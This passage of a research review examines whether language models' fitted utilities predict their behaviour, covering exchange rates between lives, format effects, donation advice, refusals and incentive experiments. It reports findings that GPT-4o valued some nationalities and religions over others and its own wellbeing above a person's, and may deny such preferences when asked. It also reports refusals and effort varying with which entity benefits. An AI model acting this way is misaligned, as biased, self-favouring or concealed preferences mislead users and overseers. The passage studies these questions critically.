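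A painting's fame could also produce a match. A model that names the museum's best-known painting in answer to an open-ended question may also pick it in most pairs, because the training text mentions and praises it most. The baseline of utilities fitted to a different model would help too, by showing how much of the match comes from training text the models share.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have tested the link more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a simulated citizens' assembly's answers to forced choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it named its highest-utility option in open-ended questions fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They read this as a sign that the model still used its utilities. The overall rates can't show that, because most of the matches may come from questions that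 the training hardly affected. The informative cases are those where training changed which option came first. If the open-ended answer changed along with it, forced choices and open-ended answers would share something that the training altered.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate how much of one good a model would give up for another. They fitted utilities to options of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, and then drew a curve through them for each good:

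U(N) = a ln N + b.

The logarithm means that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. They dropped any good whose utilities lay too far from such a curve. Two amounts are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of the good with the higher intercept is therefore worth

exp((b(high) − b(low)) / a)

units of the other.

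By this method's estimate, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences if a user asks about them directly.

These exchange rates depend heavily on the slope a. Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 63% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.46 if each option's noise has a standard deviation of 1. The exchange rate is ten to one if a is 0.2, but about two to one if a is 0.7. A model whose utility rises slowly with the number of lives will thus show extreme exchange rates even when its preference between equal numbers of people is mild.

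#### News or decision

Critics objected that asking a model which state of the world it prefers is like asking which of two pieces of news is more welcome, and that its answer need not match what it would do if it had to choose which group to save. News that sixty people recovered from a terminal illness might be more welcome if they lived in a poor country than in a rich one, because fewer patients in the poor country would have recovered otherwise. A model could rank the reports that way and still treat the two groups equally when allocating medicine.

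Critics also pointed out that a system deciding about lives would probably reason first, whereas these utilities come from one-letter answers. One author wrote in an online discussion that the exchange rates come much closer to one when models reason before answering. If so, the tenfold rates describe a model's immediate answers and would poorly predict the answers it gives after reasoning.

#### Allowing a neutral answer

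A forced choice also leaves a model no way to show that it values two groups equally, except by splitting its answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much this matters for GPT-4o. It compared every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis in both directions and repeated each question three times. The model answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle in one version, and on a four-point scale without a midpoint in the other.

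With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score of 0.50. With the four-point scale, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. Khan and colleagues concluded that the model largely constructs its answers to suit the format of the question.

They averaged ratings instead of fitting log-utility curves, so they did not recompute the exchange rates, but their result shows that the ranking of nationalities does not carry over to a slightly different questionnaire. If the model scored both options and answered "No preference" only when the scores were close, some of the 55 pairs should have fallen outside that margin, unless it was very wide. The unanimous result looks more like a rule that nationality should not matter, which the model applies whenever the format allows it. Such a rule would be a local heuristic. The forced-choice hierarchy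 is still not random, because a similar one appears whenever the neutral answer is missing.

Zhou and Ackerman found hierarchies of this kind in newer models. In the country list, saving 60 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo ranked among the top three options for four of their seven models, and saving one person in Russia or Saudi Arabia ranked among the bottom three for six. In the religion list, saving one Christian ranked last of 168 options for five models.

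A group can rank last without an extreme exchange rate. For GLM-5.1, one of the five, saving one Christian had a utility of −2.26 and saving one atheist −2.19. Utilities in its list rise by about 4.3 from one person to 1,000, or roughly 0.6 per unit of ln N, so one atheist is worth about 1.1 Christians. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian scored slightly higher than saving one atheist, and saving 1,000 Christians ranked first in the list. The tenfold rate for GPT-4o therefore doesn't describe language models in general.

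### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a wider comparison of stated preferences with other behavior. They tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. They asked each model which entity it preferred in all 2,556 pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, then converted the answers into Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into scores much as the Bradley–Terry model does. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings correlated with the Elo orderings at 0.91 to 0.92.

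In separate queries, the models then gave advice to a simulated user. When the user asked which of two entities to donate to, the ratings from the advice correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These are the strongest transfer results in any of the studies, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinion. Dividing a sum is a more demanding test because its format differs from a pairwise choice.

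Refusals differ more from the original task, because the model isn't choosing between the entities. The researchers removed the prompting tricks that discouraged refusals and counted how many attempts each question needed, up to 100, before the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They called the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about their least preferred entities and in 96% to 99% of refusals about their most preferred ones.

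A single score could produce both the advice and the refusals, but so could a property of the entities. For example, a controversial organization might rank low and also trigger the model's training to avoid controversy. The correlations don't establish causation, as Slama and colleagues say, and can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The results for accuracy were weaker. The researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model that correct answers would help a user win a competition and donate the prize to a particular entity. On the main set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 across the 72 entities. Two others showed no relationship. The fifth tended to be more accurate for entities it preferred less, a correlation that missed the preregistered threshold on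 the main set but passed it on a second set of 3,270 questions.

Even the positive effects were small. The larger one raised accuracy from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, about 64 more correct answers in 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 is high only because averaging over so many questions leaves little noise. The model that did worse for preferred entities also refused to answer more often when those entities stood to gain, which is hard to reconcile with a single score that moves all of a model's behavior in the same direction.

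The models also attempted longer tasks with tools: 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, with five attempts per task and entity. No model showed a significant difference between the two groups on either benchmark. But each model made only 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench, so the study could detect only large effects. If a model solves 70% of the tasks and the attempts are independent, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points on GAIA or 9 on Cybench. It would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

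### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman designed a larger test of whether a model does better work for outcomes it prefers. They used the utilities from their four lists and set four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. In each comparison, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking of a list, and the other named one from the bottom third of the same list.

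Three other language models then judged the two texts without seeing the prompts' outcomes. They read each pair in both orders, could declare a tie, and decided by majority. With 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and list, there were 8,400 pairs of texts, and 3,865 of them had a winner. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of these, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

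A null result means little if the judges can't detect better writing or the models can't produce it on request, so the researchers ran the same tasks with other changes to the prompt. One pair of prompts differed only in an added instruction to try as hard as possible. Another pair called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. A third compared a harmful cause, such as funding research on bioweapons, with a competition that named no cause.

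| Comparison | Share won by the first text (%) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort instruction vs. none | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" vs. "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| High-utility vs. low-utility outcome | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| High-utility outcome vs. ordinary baseline | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
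| Harmful cause vs. no cause | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

After correction for multiple tests, the effort instruction significantly improved results in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations, while the incentive of a preferred outcome did so in none. The upper end of the incentive's confidence interval, 53.6%, corresponds to log-odds of 0.14, compared with 1.20 for the effort instruction, so on average the incentive had at most about an eighth of the instruction's effect.

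Essay length shows the same contrast. The effort instruction made essays 17 words longer on average, and the preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the null result.

A stronger incentive might have worked, so the researchers checked whether the preferred side won more often when the two utilities were further apart. They found no significant trend (odds ratio 1.03 per unit of utility, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.14). However, the tenth of the pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. With roughly 390 decided pairs in each tenth, chance alone would produce a deviation that large in at least one of the ten groups about 4% of the time. The researchers attribute the high win rate to the policy list, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low. Several of those policies, such as a national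 ban on abortion or a broader death penalty, resemble the harmful causes more than a small reward.

### Why preferences might fail to transfer

The controls are strong evidence that the models had not already reached their best performance on the writing tasks. The effort instruction led to better writing than a prompt that promised to fund care at a children's hospital, but high-utility outcomes did not. The models may have reached a ceiling on objective benchmarks. Zhou and Ackerman found that preferred outcomes did not help on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (57.7% solved for high-utility outcomes, 59.5% for low and 57.3% for none), but neither did a strong effort prompt. The BoolQ questions may be similar, since a model that answers at once, with little reasoning, has few ways to try harder.

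**The models may not have believed the offer.** A sponsor would be unlikely to save 1,000 people from terminal illness because someone wrote the best incident report. The models did not simply ignore the sponsor, since harmful causes in the same competition changed their writing. But that effect may not depend on belief. Training to avoid assisting with bioweapons could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not the prompt is credible. The AI Security Institute tested more plausible offers, in which a user donates a prize, and found only small effects on accuracy. Asking the models how likely the sponsor was to pay, then looking for an incentive effect among the offers they rate as likely to be paid, would test this explanation.

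A model can have a shared value scale that doesn't affect its effort. The scale determines which option the model picks, but it would affect how well the model writes an essay only if the model worked out that a better essay makes a preferred outcome more likely and acted on that. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may push models to perform well regardless of who benefits, which would leave little room for preferences to affect their effort.

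The incentive experiment does count against the stronger claim that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly. The high-utility and low-utility texts tied, which would also happen if a model wanted each of these outcomes and did not mind effort. It would write its best essay to save one cockroach as well as to save 1,000 people. But then the effort instruction would not have improved the essays, and essays written with it won more than three quarters of the decided comparisons.

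Some evidence suggests that a model's effort can depend on who benefits. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task that leads to a donation varies with the recipient. Persistence is a decision about whether to continue, so it may be closer to a choice between outcomes than paragraph quality is.

**There is no shared scale.** Rules that apply only to the questionnaire would explain the null result on incentives, but not the donation advice or the refusals. Rules about particular subjects, such as which charities deserve support, are consistent with all three results. Lack of motivation also can't explain every failure, because some involve choices rather than effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models express in standard questionnaires with those inferred from their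 moves in strategic games. The questionnaires implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did, and the gap in environmental concern appeared in every model. A single set of value weights should have produced similar estimates in both, although moves in a game also depend on what a model expects its partner to do.

The linear probes predict fitted utilities from activations, but this does not show that the model uses those utilities to choose or to act.

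Planting a known preference would help researchers tell whether a model lacks a value scale or has an inactive one. They could train a model to follow a known utility function over a varied list of outcomes, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios, confirm that the model also follows it in new comparisons and larger menus, and then offer its top outcomes as incentives. If the essays still didn't improve, the incentive test could not detect a scale even when one is present, and the null results for ordinary models would be weak evidence about whether they have one. If the essays did improve, those null results would be much stronger evidence against a scale of that kind.
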